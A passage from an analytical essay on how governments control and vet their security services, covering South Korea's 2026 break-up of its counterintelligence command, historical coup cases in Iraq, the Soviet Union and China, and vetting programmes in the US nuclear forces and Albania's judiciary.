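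Other parts of this account rest on charges and allegations. *Defense ministry to dismantle counterintelligence command* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the command sent personnel to the National Election Commission on Yoon's orders to investigate far-right claims of election fraud, and that it supported plans to detain politicians. Prosecutors charged Yeo with insurrection-related offences. Special prosecutors were also examining whether the command had drafted plans for a joint investigation headquarters under martial law. If it had, it was preparing to use the same legal instrument Chun had used 45 years earlier, which no reform since 1979 had taken away.

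Unlike Chun, who had used the command against the government he served, Yeo took orders from his minister and president. Screening officers for loyalty to the president does nothing to prevent a self-coup, and may make one easier by removing officers who would refuse to take part. The Constitutional Court said parliament was able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

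### The break-up of 2026

On 8 January 2026 an advisory committee recommended dissolving the command. Its reasoning, as the chairman of the responsible subcommittee, Hong Hyun-ik, explained it, was that one body should not hold both information and investigative powers. He added that in most advanced countries counterintelligence agencies have no power to investigate crimes. The defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, announced a plan on similar lines on 10 June. Russia had broken up the KGB in the same spirit in 1991. The Korean plan divided the command's work as follows:

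- The new Defense Counterintelligence Headquarters hunts spies and terrorists and protects the defence industry and military networks. It does not conduct full criminal investigations.
- The new Defense Security Support Group inspects security at corps level and above, and investigates security incidents.
- The ministry's existing Investigation Headquarters took over cases of espionage and leaked secrets, along with the right to lead joint investigations under martial law.

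The plan also abolished the work that had given the command its power over officers. The draft decree for the new headquarters, described by Jeon (2026) in *Defense Ministry proposes rules to formally ban activity monitoring*, bans "activity monitoring", defined as gathering and distributing information on how units and their commanders perform, including their training and readiness. It also bans "personnel intelligence", defined as collecting details of a person's circumstances, relationships and standing among colleagues that have no direct bearing on counterintelligence. The draft reserves at least half of the posts for civilians, which restores in another form the limit that the 2022 draft had dropped.

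The rules on background checks are harder to follow. The Asia Business Daily's *Dissolution of Defense Counterintelligence Command That Led 12·3 Martial Law* lists these checks among both the functions to abolish and those to transfer, probably because of a translation problem. *Counterintelligence Command Dissolved After 49 Years* (Moon Jang-won, 2026), a Korean report on the June plan, lists the gathering of *sepyeong*, an officer's reputation among those who know him, as an abolished task. A formal check of a person's identity and record is a different procedure, which the armed forces still need before they give anyone access to secrets.

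### Who screens the officers now

In January, the committee advised giving formal checks to the body that became the Security Support Group. For generals, the group would collect only basic data, under the direction of the ministry's inspector general. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The Republic of Korea Has Completed the Reorganization of Its Military Counterintelligence* (2026) confirms that the group is responsible for "centralized vetting". Most likely, then, about 200 people in the group gather the facts, the inspector general's office supervises them, and the minister and president decide. It is less certain that the ministry adopted the inspector general's role as the committee proposed.

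Soon after the reform, on 30 November 2026, a new defence minister, Kang Shin-chul, announced appointments to six of the eight four-star posts (Hwang, 2026, *Six new four-star generals*). The reform gives ministers less information about the people they promote. Much of the lost information was gossip, but a general's colleagues may be the only people who know that he talks about overthrowing the government.

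Old practices may also have survived in the rules. In October Seoul Shinmun (2026) reported criticism that reputation-gathering and activity monitoring remained in effect at the new bodies because the relevant directives had not changed. In its headline, the newspaper described agents as caught between spying illegally if they collect such material and neglecting their duty if they do not. It also found that about 590,000 records on the activities of reservists still existed. A later chief could open these files even under a ban on collecting new information.

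### Who screened the screeners

Ahn promised to exclude anybody involved in the martial law episode or suspected of misconduct, and to choose the rest through "rigorous vetting", according to Herald Business. The plan did not name an independent body to do the vetting. NewsTomato's *Some 460 Counterintelligence Staff Return to Their Units* (2026) reports that a ministry official later said the institutions concerned had settled the sorting among themselves over several rounds, taking account of people's wishes, careers, service records and future usefulness.

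Of about 3,000 staff, some 1,500 went to the new headquarters, 200 to the Security Support Group and 200 to the Investigation Headquarters. About 460 career soldiers returned to their services. The remaining 600 or so were conscripts whose posts would end with their service. Excluding the conscripts, about four in five people stayed in the same line of work. The new headquarters also kept the old site in Gwacheon, south of Seoul.

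Its first head, Major General Pyon Mu-sam, had been the old command's acting chief and had overseen its closure. The January committee had wanted the ministry to consider a civilian for the post. Nothing suggests that Pyon was disloyal, and his knowledge of the staff may have helped him identify the culprits. But the service records used in the sorting presumably came largely from the command itself, so they would be a poor way to find out whether its officers had protected one another before 2026.

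One of the ministry's changes could matter more in the long run. The Asia Business Daily's *Counterintelligence Command Disappears into History After 49 Years* reports that the ministry planned to move the staff from the command's separate personnel system into the military-wide one. A future chief would then find it harder to reward loyal subordinates without outsiders noticing.

### Outside oversight

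The June plan called for a senior government auditor from outside the new headquarters to serve as its inspection chief. It also created a ministry unit to supervise the intelligence and security bodies, and a committee of civilian experts to check that those bodies obey the law. The advisory committee had proposed placing the civilian experts inside the new agency, but the ministry put them directly under the minister. The draft decrees would also let the Investigation Headquarters investigate counterintelligence staff who exceed their authority.

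These checks would have made Chun's coup harder. A counterintelligence chief who wants to arrest the army chief of staff now has to persuade another body to do it, and that body can investigate him. But the inspectors, the experts and all three successor bodies work under the same defence minister, and in 2024 it was the minister who gave Yeo the list. A minister and president who plan a self-coup together could disable all of the ministry's internal checks at once.

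Parliament is the main check that does not answer to the minister. The headquarters must report regularly on its guidelines, and on its main activities when a parliamentary committee asks. On 30 October 2026 the intelligence committee held an audit at the headquarters, and iNews24's photographs show Pyon attending. The government also promised a law that would define what counterintelligence staff may do and set penalties. A law would give better protection than a decree because a president could not repeal it alone.

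The Investigation Headquarters deserves at least as much scrutiny as the new counterintelligence body. It has detectives and handles the most serious cases, and under martial law its chief would hold the position from which Chun rose, though without Chun's weekly reports on every general. Those reports helped the command know whom to arrest and whom to telephone, so abolishing them may protect the government more than transferring the investigators does.

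### The security objections

Chun In-bum opposed the break-up, arguing that "the primary role of the DCC lies in preventing military coups". He compared the reform to cutting off the president's arms and legs, and argued that officers behave better when they know somebody is writing reports on them. He pointed out that three liberal presidents had kept the command. He wanted it to be stronger and to report directly to the president.

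His claim about deterrence is plausible, and fits the finding that autocracies with secret police have fewer coup attempts. But the command's own chief led the only successful coup during its existence. Direct reporting to the president would reduce the risk that a minister suppresses a warning, as Jang feared in 2013, but it would also have put Yeo directly under Yoon.

Other critics worried that South Korea would become worse at catching foreign spies. In July, Seoul Shinmun's *Decades in Counterintelligence, Then Back to Their Branches* (2026) described fears that experienced agents would have to compete with ordinary officers from 2027 and would gradually disappear from the profession. It put the number returning to their branches at about 1,000, apparently counting the conscripts. The ministry replied that it would follow the officers' careers individually, and that promotion boards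 would assess them as counterintelligence specialists so that they were not disadvantaged. Breaking this promise could raise the risk of a coup as well as hurt morale, because the Argentine evidence suggests that officers with blocked careers are among those most open to a coup.

A Korea JoongAng Daily editorial warned that methods and accumulated intelligence could be lost in the transfer, and that the successors could become new centres of power or fight one another. Some observers expected intelligence to reach investigators more slowly. The committee's answer was a joint body for sharing information, according to The Korea Times' *Defense Counterintelligence Command involved in martial law bid to be dismantled*. At the launch in August, the ministry said the three organisations would work together closely during the transition, as The Korea Times' *Defense ministry launches new counterintelligence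 headquarters* reports.

Close cooperation would help to catch spies, but it would also rebuild some of the connections that the reform was meant to cut. The ministry could limit the damage by allowing the exchange of evidence in particular espionage cases but not of information about officers. Two weeks after the change, the Ukrainian intelligence service thought the reform was unlikely to weaken South Korean counterintelligence, though it expected a shift towards industrial espionage.

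### How far the case generalises

The events of 1979 show that a security service can threaten a government even without divisions of its own, but not how often such a service turns on a government. South Korea's command is famous partly because its chief succeeded, and the records are good partly because the country later became a democracy and put him on trial. If the command quietly stopped a dozen plots, the only evidence may be that some officers retired early.

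The command may have deterred military coups after 1980, but their long absence does not prove that it did. President Kim Young-sam also removed the Hana faction from senior posts in 1993, and free elections gave officers less hope that the public would accept a general as president.

The case also cannot show that the KCIA's collapse caused the coup. Chun lost his rival and his president on the same evening, and soon afterwards he faced losing his job. Any of the three might have been enough to cause the coup. In 2024 the rival agency was working and the plot failed, which supports the view that a rival matters, but parliament, the courts and the public were also all much stronger by then.

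The successor bodies have existed for four months, under a government that created them to prevent abuse. They will not be fully tested until a president wants to misuse them. Until then, outsiders can look for smaller signs, such as whether the ministry destroys the reservists' files, whether parliament passes the promised law, and whether the next head of the counterintelligence headquarters comes from outside the old command.

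## Security chiefs and rival agencies in Iraq, the Soviet Union and China

South Korea broke up its security command under an elected government. Iraq, the Soviet Union and China had no free elections or independent courts, and relied on kinship, party supervision, rival agencies and dismissal to control similar bodies. The table compares four of their security chiefs.

| Chief | What he controlled | What he tried | What stopped him | What changed |
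|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazim Kzar, Iraq, 1973 | Political police | To kill the president and his deputy | A late aeroplane | Closer party supervision, later more rival agencies |
| Lavrenty Beria, Soviet Union, 1953 | Police, secret police, internal troops, Kremlin guards | Disputed | Party colleagues and army officers | A separate KGB under party control |
| Vladimir Kryuchkov, Soviet Union, 1991 | The KGB, including the president's guards and telephones | To force out the president | Public resistance and units that would not attack | Several successor services |
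| Zhang Shengmin, China, 2017–2026 | Investigations of military officers | No known attempt | Not applicable | A new head of the inspectorate |

### Kzar's plot

The Baath Party took power in Iraq in July 1968. Nazim Kzar, whose name also appears as Nadhim Kazzar, became head of General Security, the political police, in 1969. The encyclopedia article *Nadhim Kzar* quotes the writer Con Coughlin's view that Kzar's men killed hundreds and perhaps thousands of people. Country Studies describes him as a Shia who resented the dominance of Sunnis and of men from Tikrit.

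Kzar planned to kill President Ahmad Hasan al-Bakr and his deputy, Saddam Hussein, on 30 June 1973, when Saddam would be at the airport to meet Bakr on his return from Bulgaria. This account, from Asharq Al-Awsat, is second-hand. It comes from Saddam, one of the intended victims, through Aziz Mohammed, a former leader of Iraq's Communists. Kzar also took the interior and defence ministers hostage, which removed two of the men best placed to send forces against him. Like Chun Doo-hwan six years later, he used powers of detention for much of what would otherwise have required troops.

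The plan failed because Bakr's flight was late and the killers did not carry out the attack. Kzar fled towards Iran with his hostages, and the defence minister died before government forces caught the group. A special court had Kzar executed within days.

Quinlivan calls Kzar Iraq's only security chief at the time, but the Baath Party had already begun to build a rival service. According to *Revolutionary Iraq 1968-1973*, the party's own account of its first years in power, the party had been developing a special security branch since 1968, first called the "Public Relations Bureau". The account praises this branch for breaking up other conspiracies but does not credit it with discovering Kzar's. The branch's members had little formal experience, so this is weak evidence about what a mature rival could have done, but founding a second agency did not protect the ruler immediately.

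The party explained that it had trusted its own members too much. It had put them into General Security to control a police force it regarded as rotten, but it treated party membership as proof of loyalty and failed to supervise them closely, and some of them joined the plot. The party had reason to blame too much trust, a flattering fault, and its official history omits Kzar's name and any grievance he had. But a ruling party seldom admits a mistake about its own security service, so the admission probably deserves some belief.

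The leadership made extensive changes to General Security but did not want to weaken it, arguing that without it "we would lose an eye which the Revolution and the people need". Instead, it tightened party supervision, which strengthened Saddam, who increasingly controlled the party's own security work. Musa and Al-Waily (2024) describe coup attempts by regime insiders between 1973 and 1979 and the purges that followed, whose victims included many perceived opponents. Saddam became president in July 1979 and began a massive purge of the party within days.

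### Saddam's overlapping agencies

As president, Saddam kept General Security and expanded the party's security branch into a foreign and domestic intelligence service, usually called the Mukhabarat. Military intelligence watched the army, and the party's branches reported on everybody. In the early 1990s he added a separate military security service to watch officers.

Saddam's most trusted agency was the Special Security Organization, which his cousin and son-in-law Hussein Kamel built up during the war with Iran. It protected Saddam, screened men for the Republican Guard and the smaller Special Republican Guard, and kept officers in those units to watch their commanders. It also monitored the other agencies. Saddam controlled it partly by recruiting from tribes close to his own, and his son Qusay ran it from the early 1990s. Its staff were also under surveillance, and rival agencies could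 reach the presidential office independently.

Kinship did not fully protect Saddam. Quinlivan notes that he had married two daughters to important officials to bind them to him. The husbands, Hussein Kamel and his brother, defected to Jordan in 1995, and relatives killed them after they returned the next year. Hussein Kamel no longer ran the organisation when he left. He may have fled rather than attempt a coup because he saw no chance of success, though he may simply have lost a family quarrel.

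Captured records show some of this system's routine work. Kurdish fighters seized tonnes of files in 1991, and many more became available after the invasion of 2003. Middle East Watch, a human rights group, studied the first collection in *Bureaucracy of Repression* (1994). Quinlivan cites its finding that local offices of General Security received completed forms from the 1987 census, with instructions to maintain them as a regular source of information. Failure to register for that census carried the death penalty.

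Joseph Sassoon's *Saddam Hussein's Ba'th Party* (2012), which draws on the later collections, describes how the authorities checked both applicants for sensitive posts and their relatives, often by asking the local party branch. The agencies were therefore less independent than they looked, because several of them could be relying on the same branch secretary.

The records are also limited because officials wrote them for superiors who could punish them. A file that reports many suspicious neighbours may show mainly that the official who wrote it wanted to appear busy. Skilled plotters would have left little trace in the files.

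### What Saddam gained and what it cost

Saddam survived several plots after 1979. Screening could fail, as it did with the Jubbur tribe. Quinlivan records that by 1982 the regime was specially recruiting Jubburi men for the expanding Republican Guard. In January 1990 a group of Jubburi officers planned to kill Saddam, but the security services uncovered the plot first. In 1996 the services broke up a plot by the Iraqi National Accord, an exile group backed by the CIA, and arrested more than a hundred people, many of them officers.

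Some of the plotters came from units that the Special Security Organization was supposed to keep loyal. Its checks had either missed disloyal recruits or passed loyal ones who later turned against Saddam. Informers and intercepted messages seem to have protected him better than these checks did, although the plots that became public are mostly the ones his services uncovered.

The drawback was clearest in the war with Iran. The Republican Guard was then little more than one large brigade, and Saddam at first kept it out of the September 1980 invasion to guard him. Iraqi troops reached Khorramshahr within days but could not clear the city of Iranian infantry. Quinlivan writes that the Guard and a special forces brigade had to rush through urban warfare training before joining the attack. Iraq took the city on 24 October. Even then, one Guard unit went back to Baghdad to protect the regime.

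The party could trust its militia, the Popular Army, but the force was not much use against an enemy with artillery. It grew to perhaps 650,000 men during the war, with light weapons and little training. Commanders kept it mostly in rear areas and on quiet parts of the front, and it often collapsed when the Iranians attacked.

Caitlin Talmadge uses captured Iraqi records in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) to argue that some of this damage was reversible. Iraqi units fought poorly while Saddam restricted training and closely controlled commanders. After serious defeats in 1986, he gave some commanders more freedom and promoted more officers for competence. Those commanders' units fought much better, and no coup followed. This fits McMahon and Slantchev's argument that a grave outside threat makes generals safer to trust. It also suggests that Saddam could have had a better army earlier without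 much more risk, though he could not have known that in 1980.

Honest reporting was harder to restore. Kevin Woods and colleagues interviewed captured commanders and read seized documents for the *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006). They describe officers who sent good news upwards because reporting bad news was dangerous, and commanders who could not coordinate freely with neighbouring units. In December 2002, Republican Guard commanders learned of a new plan to defend Baghdad in concentric rings. One objected, but Saddam had already approved it.

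The agencies probably did more harm to Saddam's judgement before the 2003 war than to Iraq's chances of winning it, since an Iraqi army with better officers would still have lost to the United States. Agencies that report separately help a ruler when each fears that another will expose its lies. In Iraq they often feared Saddam more than one another, and all had the same reason to tell him what he wanted to hear.

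### Beria's arrest

Lavrenty Beria ran Stalin's secret police from 1938 to 1945. After Stalin died in March 1953, he took over an enlarged Interior Ministry that combined the ordinary police with the secret police. The ministry had its own troops, guarded the other Soviet leaders and had files on many of them.

Beria's plans for these powers are uncertain. He backed an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners, stopped a fabricated case against Kremlin doctors and wanted a softer policy in East Germany. Nikita Khrushchev and other colleagues later accused him of preparing to seize power. Amy Knight, in her biography *Beria* (1993), doubts that he was planning a coup. His colleagues had good reason to fear him either way, because they would have had no one to turn to for protection if he had started arresting people.

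Beria's opponents in the party leadership therefore turned to the army. On 26 June 1953 Marshal Georgy Zhukov, General Kirill Moskalenko and several other officers entered the Kremlin in cars that Beria's guards did not search. They waited near the room where the party leaders were meeting and came in at a signal to arrest him. Because his guards still controlled the building, the officers kept him there until night. They then took him to a military jail and later held him in a bunker at Moscow's air defence headquarters, while army units moved into the city. A special court sentenced him to death in December.

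Khrushchev's group had found armed people whom Beria had not chosen and could not easily punish. A ruler who tests his security chief needs the same kind of people. Beria's service had informers in the army, but the conspirators told most of the officers about the plan only at the last moment, which gave informers almost no time to act. The ministry did not fight for Beria after his removal. One of his deputies, Ivan Serov, cooperated with the winners and became the first head of the KGB.

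### Party control of the KGB

Khrushchev and his colleagues created the KGB in March 1954 as a committee separate from the Interior Ministry, so that one man no longer ran both the ordinary police and the secret police. A department of the party's Central Committee supervised the KGB, and the party had to approve its senior appointments. The KGB also needed permission from party leaders to investigate senior party officials. Party organisations inside the service gave the leadership another source of information.

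These controls made the KGB safer for the party but not necessarily for the party's leader. In October 1964 Leonid Brezhnev and other senior officials removed Khrushchev. A KGB chief loyal to Khrushchev would have warned him, but Vladimir Semichastny helped them. He arranged the guards and met Khrushchev at the airport when the leadership summoned him back from holiday. This was not a coup in the strict sense, because the Central Committee had the authority to dismiss Khrushchev and voted to do so.

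Khrushchev did receive a warning by another route. Vasily Galyukov, a former KGB man who had guarded one of the plotters, told Khrushchev's son Sergei about the plot. Khrushchev asked a colleague to investigate and went on holiday. An informant outside the official channel is useful to a ruler only if someone trustworthy can investigate the information.

Brezhnev took more care. In 1967 he replaced Semichastny with Yuri Andropov and gave him two deputies, Semyon Tsvigun and Georgy Tsinev, who were old associates of Brezhnev's. Andropov never moved against Brezhnev and became the country's leader only after Brezhnev died in 1982.

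### Kryuchkov and the August coup

When Vladimir Kryuchkov became head of the KGB in 1988, it already watched the army through counterintelligence officers, ran the government's secure telephones, guarded Mikhail Gorbachev and had its own special forces. Gorbachev therefore depended on one service for his safety and for warnings about his colleagues.

Kryuchkov opposed a treaty that would have given the Soviet republics more power. Gorbachev planned to start signing it on 20 August 1991. Kryuchkov may also have been protecting his job. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, later wrote that in July he and Gorbachev had discussed dismissing Kryuchkov, and that the KGB had recorded the conversation. If so, Kryuchkov, like Chun, had reason to think that staying loyal would do little to protect his job.

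On 18 August a delegation flew to Gorbachev's holiday house in Crimea and demanded that he declare a state of emergency or hand over power. The KGB had cut his telephone lines. He refused, and most of his personal bodyguards stayed with him. The plotters then announced that he was ill and that an emergency committee had taken charge.

The committee included the heads of the KGB, the army and the Interior Ministry. All three had joined the same plot, although their forces were separate and could on paper check one another. This was the common-cause failure described earlier, and adding a fourth minister from the same circle would probably have made little difference.

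The chiefs lacked control over their subordinates. Early on 19 August 1991, the KGB's Alpha group surrounded Yeltsin's country house but received no order to seize him, and he drove to the Russian parliament, where large crowds gathered to defend the building. The plotters planned an assault for the night of 20 August, but officers of Alpha and another KGB unit, Vympel, refused to carry it out, and several army commanders also held back. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles that night. The defence minister withdrew his troops the next day, and the authorities arrested Kryuchkov, the KGB chairman.

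Alpha's officers had reason to be cautious, because they had taken part in an attack in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, that January, and leaders in Moscow had then avoided responsibility for the deaths. Choulis expects fear of punishment to keep agents loyal, but here it made them less willing to obey their own chief, because they could no longer tell which side would punish them.

The case offers limited support for rival agencies. The Russian republic had set up its own KGB a few months earlier, and its head, Viktor Ivanenko, telephoned Soviet KGB officers to talk them out of an attack. But his staff was very small, and the crowds, Yeltsin's popularity and the plotters' hesitation probably mattered more. A ruler could not easily plan for any of these.

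### The KGB in pieces

Gorbachev appointed Vadim Bakatin to take the KGB apart. The army took over the KGB's combat troops, and foreign intelligence became a separate service. Other bodies received the border troops and government communications, and the leaders' guards and the Alpha unit came under the president's control. Most domestic security work stayed in one agency, which was renamed several times and has been the Federal Security Service (FSB) since 1995.

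In December 1991 Yeltsin ordered a merger of Russia's security service with its Interior Ministry, which would have recreated the combination Beria had controlled. The Constitutional Court struck down the decree the next month. In 2003 Vladimir Putin returned the border troops to the FSB, which he had once headed, and divided the communications agency between the FSB and other bodies. Most of the staff stayed in security work throughout these changes, and Russia never carried out a general screening of former KGB officers.

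### China's military inspectors

The Chinese Communist Party controls the armed forces through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The commission's Discipline Inspection Commission investigates officers for corruption and disloyalty. Together with a supervisory commission under the same head, it can use an investigation to end the career of almost anyone in the armed forces. It therefore counts as a vetting body here, although other offices formally decide promotions.

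Zhang Shengmin became head of the inspectorate in 2017 and joined the Central Military Commission later that year, according to The Strategist's *Xi’s latest moves show corruption is still a big military problem*. He had spent most of his career in the missile force and in political work. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen, and promoted Zhang, who was still chief inspector, to replace him. The other vice-chairman was Zhang Youxia, an unrelated career soldier.

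Three months later the authorities announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia and of Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department. Xinhua's Chinese-language announcement confirms that the military inspectors conducted it with the approval of the party centre and the Central Military Commission. In August 2026 the two men lost their seats on the state commission, the government counterpart of the party body. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reports that this left two active members out of seven. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military for serious discipline, law* (2026) dates their expulsion from the party to 21 September.

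The official charges included forming cliques, dishonesty towards the party and taking large bribes for promotions. The Central Military Commission considered the penalties before the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, approved them. By then the commission's only active members were Xi and Zhang Shengmin. Zhang Shengmin therefore sat on the body that reviewed a case his own office had opened.

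Xi had appointed a new head of the inspectorate by then. Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, reported on 3 July 2026 that Zhang Shuguang now led both the discipline and supervisory commissions and that Zhang Shengmin no longer held the discipline post. AsiaOne's *China's Xi taps new military anti-graft chief, promotes 2 generals* (2026) describes the new chief as a veteran anti-corruption officer. Zhang Shuguang ran a bureau there around 2017, the year Zhang Shengmin took over the inspectorate, and later headed discipline inspection in the army.

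At a meeting at the end of October 2026, the party promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) describes him as the only member of the military commission besides Xi, its chairman. The same report lists a post for him in the military inspectorate, but the official biography published that day does not. The biography lists him as vice-chairman of the party and state military commissions and deputy secretary of the party-wide discipline commission. Caixin's list of personnel changes at the meeting records 33 people expelled from the party, including 24 full members of the Central Committee.

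### How powerful the inspectors are

Those appointments and expulsions are on the public record, but outsiders cannot see who chooses the inspectorate's targets, so they can only infer how much power it has. *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?* (Wuthnow 2026) makes the strongest case for concern. Xi's reforms of 2015 and 2016 gave him several ways to watch the army, including the inspectorate, military courts and a Political Work Department that handled appointments. Purges have since removed leaders of the other supervisory bodies. Wuthnow infers that power has become concentrated in the inspectorate, that it could develop interests of its own, and that nobody outside the military except Xi checks it. Civilian auditors and the Ministry of State Security, for example, were not given that role.

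The Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping's Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated* says that Zhang Shengmin probably took part in investigating his colleagues and clearly benefited from their fall, but this does not show that he directed the purge. If Xi picked the targets, the inspectorate may be a powerful instrument with little autonomy. Saunders, in *PLA Watch #17*, treats the January purge as a test of how much autonomy Xi allows the armed forces as a whole.

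A vice-chairman also seems to have less room to build a following than he once did. Wuthnow cites Daniel Mattingly's analysis of 12,000 promotions, which found that personal ties to vice-chairmen came to matter much less under Xi. Wuthnow doubts that factional struggle explains most of the purges, and thinks their main purpose was to make the forces ready for war. Of 43 senior officers removed between 2023 and 2025, 18 had some career connection with He Weidong and 10 with another fallen commission member, Miao Hua, but most had no link to either.

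Wuthnow's best example of a political purge is Zhang Youxia, who had the standing and military experience to look like a threat. He compares the outcome with Stalin's purge of his marshals, which spared Kliment Voroshilov, who had helped to carry it out. The comparison is suggestive, but Voroshilov was defence commissar, and the men who ran the secret police fared worse than he did.

The change of July 2026 came after Wuthnow wrote and can support either reading. Xi may have been limiting Zhang Shengmin by giving him higher rank but taking away his daily control of files and investigators. He may equally have been rewarding Zhang and leaving the inspectorate to somebody Zhang knew and could influence. The successor had spent years in the same organisation, so it is hard to treat the two men as independent checks on each other. Xi's intentions would be clearer if he let civilian investigators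 examine the inspectorate or filled the empty seats on the commission with officers who owed nothing to either man.

The damage to China's military partly resembles the damage to Iraq's. Wuthnow argues that the commission no longer works as a source of military advice for Xi, and that many important posts are vacant or held by people with less experience. The cases differ in that Chinese inspectors have orders to look for unrealistic training and faked readiness, so their work is partly meant to produce more honest reports. Whether it does depends on whether an officer who reports a real weakness gets help or an investigation.

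### The cases that nobody writes about

Kzar, Beria and Kryuchkov are famous because something dramatic happened to them. Choosing cases by their outcome makes betrayal look more common than it is. Suppose that in a hypothetical group of dictatorships, 10 of 200 security chiefs turn on their rulers. If historians cover all 10 but only 10 of the 190 loyal chiefs, half of the chiefs in their books are traitors, compared with one in twenty of all chiefs.

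Counting everyone who held one office reduces the problem. Seven men ran the KGB from its foundation until August 1991. Kryuchkov tried to overthrow a leader and Semichastny helped the party dismiss one. While in office, the other five did not try to remove the leader they served. Some of the problem remains, because people remember the KGB partly for how it ended. Seven chiefs are also too few for a reliable rate.

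Famous cases can also make fear of dismissal look like a better warning sign of a coup than it is. Chun and perhaps Kryuchkov acted when they were about to lose their jobs. Nikolai Yezhov, who ran Stalin's secret police at the height of the terror, had the same reason to act but did not attempt a coup. Stalin made Beria his deputy in August 1938, and by November Beria had his job. Yezhov had months to see his dismissal coming and commanded the most feared service in the country. He was shot in 1940. His predecessor, Genrikh Yagoda, had also lost the post without a fight before his execution.

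Chile is a less bloody example. Manuel Contreras, who headed the DINA secret police, reported directly to Augusto Pinochet and had great power over the regime's opponents. Pinochet dissolved the DINA in 1977, and Contreras lost control of its successor within months, but he did not lead a revolt. He may have been loyal, or he may have expected to lose because the army still backed Pinochet.

Some chiefs classed as loyal may have known of a plot and kept quiet. Rulers also invent conspiracies to justify a purge. The Soviet authorities convicted Yagoda of crimes he did not commit, and the charges against Beria included the absurd claim that he was a British agent. The winners' records are therefore a poor guide to what a fallen security chief intended.

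A loyal service does not always save the regime either. Portugal's secret police stayed with the dictatorship to the end in April 1974 but failed to prevent the coup that overthrew it. Junior army officers had already taken control of most of Lisbon when secret police agents fired on a crowd outside their headquarters, killing four people.

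## Programmes that check the people who do the vetting

Outsiders know little about how leaders in Iraq, the Soviet Union and China checked the men who ran their vetting bodies. Some governments publish their rules for checking such people, and courts and inspectors occasionally reveal how the rules worked in practice. Three well-documented cases are the US programme that clears people to work with nuclear weapons, Albania's re-evaluation of its judges and prosecutors, and USIS, a company that ran background investigations for the US government. None of these vetting bodies could have seized power, so the cases are better evidence about careless or dishonest vetting than about disloyalty among vetters.

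### Nuclear weapons staff in the United States

The Personnel Reliability Program screens people whose work gives them access to nuclear weapons or the systems that control them. The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), last amended in 2022, sets out its rules. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) still cites the manual for the eligibility criteria. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) adds the Air Force's own rules.

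A post is "critical" if its holder has both access and technical knowledge, as missile crews do, and "controlled" if the holder has only access, as many guards do. A certifying official, normally the unit's commander, must approve each person before they fill either kind of post.

Before an officer joins a missile crew, the certifying official checks his background investigation, reads his personnel file and interviews him in person. A medical adviser, known as the competent medical authority, reviews his health records and alone decides which medical facts could affect reliability, but the certifying official decides whether he gets the post. After that, the officer takes drug tests and must report anything that might affect his own reliability or a colleague's. The certifying official can suspend him at any time, for three months at first and a year at most.

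To remove the officer from the programme, the certifying official must give him written reasons within 15 working days, and the reviewing official, a more senior commander, must then approve the removal. In the Air Force, the officer can still ask for reconsideration, and his request goes up the chain of command to the headquarters office for nuclear deterrence.

Under the defence department's manual, certifying officials must be certified themselves. The reviewing official screens and certifies them before they start, and their post has the same grade as the most sensitive post in their unit. The reviewing official needs no certification unless his other duties require it, so the chain soon ends. The Air Force also lets commanders above the level of a wing, its usual base-sized formation, certify others without being certified, unless they hold a nuclear post. It bars anyone from being both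 certifying and reviewing official for the same unit, and its Vice Chief of Staff is the certifying official for the heads of its major commands. Above that level, the programme relies on elected politicians to choose the generals, which is one of the ways Hurwicz thought a chain of guardians could end.

The second signature protects staff from unfair removal, but it does much less to stop a disloyal certifying official. The reviewing official must examine every removal, but the manual does not require a second opinion on each acceptance. To place an accomplice, a certifying official would need a clean file, a willing or unsuspecting medical adviser and his own signature. Air Force staff must destroy the case file when a reviewing official rejects a removal. This protects people from the lasting effects of a false accusation, but also destroys evidence against a certifying official who repeatedly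 tries to remove loyal people.

Other rules limit the damage if one unsuitable person is accepted. Two people with only provisional certification may not form a two-person team. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which is outside the units' chain of command, oversees inspections and makes its own visits. Inspectors with access to the weapons need the same grade of certification as the people they inspect. Each service sends annual figures on certifications and removals to a senior Pentagon official, who looks for bad trends.

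These layers did not stop missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana from sharing the answers to proficiency tests, as the Air Force disclosed in January 2014. Dozens had taken part or known about it, and investigators discovered it only because they were looking into drug offences. Missile crews hold critical posts and have a duty to report one another. That duty is of little use when everyone who should report has the same reason to keep quiet, which is another example of a common-cause failure.

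### Albania's judges and prosecutors

In 2016 Albania changed its constitution so that it could re-examine every serving judge and prosecutor. Only 4 per cent of the public trusted the courts before the reform, according to Puka (2026). The vetters checked each magistrate's assets, possible links to organised crime and professional competence, and magistrates had to show they had acquired their property lawfully. An Independent Qualification Commission made the first decision, which a Special Appeal Chamber could overrule. Officials called public commissioners could appeal on the public's behalf.

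Candidates for these bodies first went through screening themselves. The Tirana Times reported that the files of 101 of the 164 applicants reached an assessment committee at the Ombudsman's office. They were competing for 12 seats on the commission, seven in the appeal chamber and two posts as public commissioners.

Foreign observers watched both this selection and the vetting itself. They worked for the International Monitoring Operation, which the European Commission led and whose board included American officials. *International Monitoring Operation*, a page by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes their powers. Each of the nine observers had at least 15 years' experience as a judge or prosecutor in their home country. They could comment on any case, ask questions at public hearings and file dissenting opinions, but they could not decide cases. A panel of at least three representatives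 could recommend that a public commissioner appeal.

The commission reached 805 decisions, according to EEAS's *Overview of the activity of vetting bodies until 06 March 2026* (2026). It confirmed 367 magistrates in their posts, dismissed 268, suspended eight and closed 162 cases without a verdict, mostly because the magistrate had resigned. The appeal chamber changed 110 of the 412 decisions that came before it. After appeals, the count was 348 confirmations, 283 dismissals and 173 closed cases, so 43 per cent of the magistrates were confirmed.

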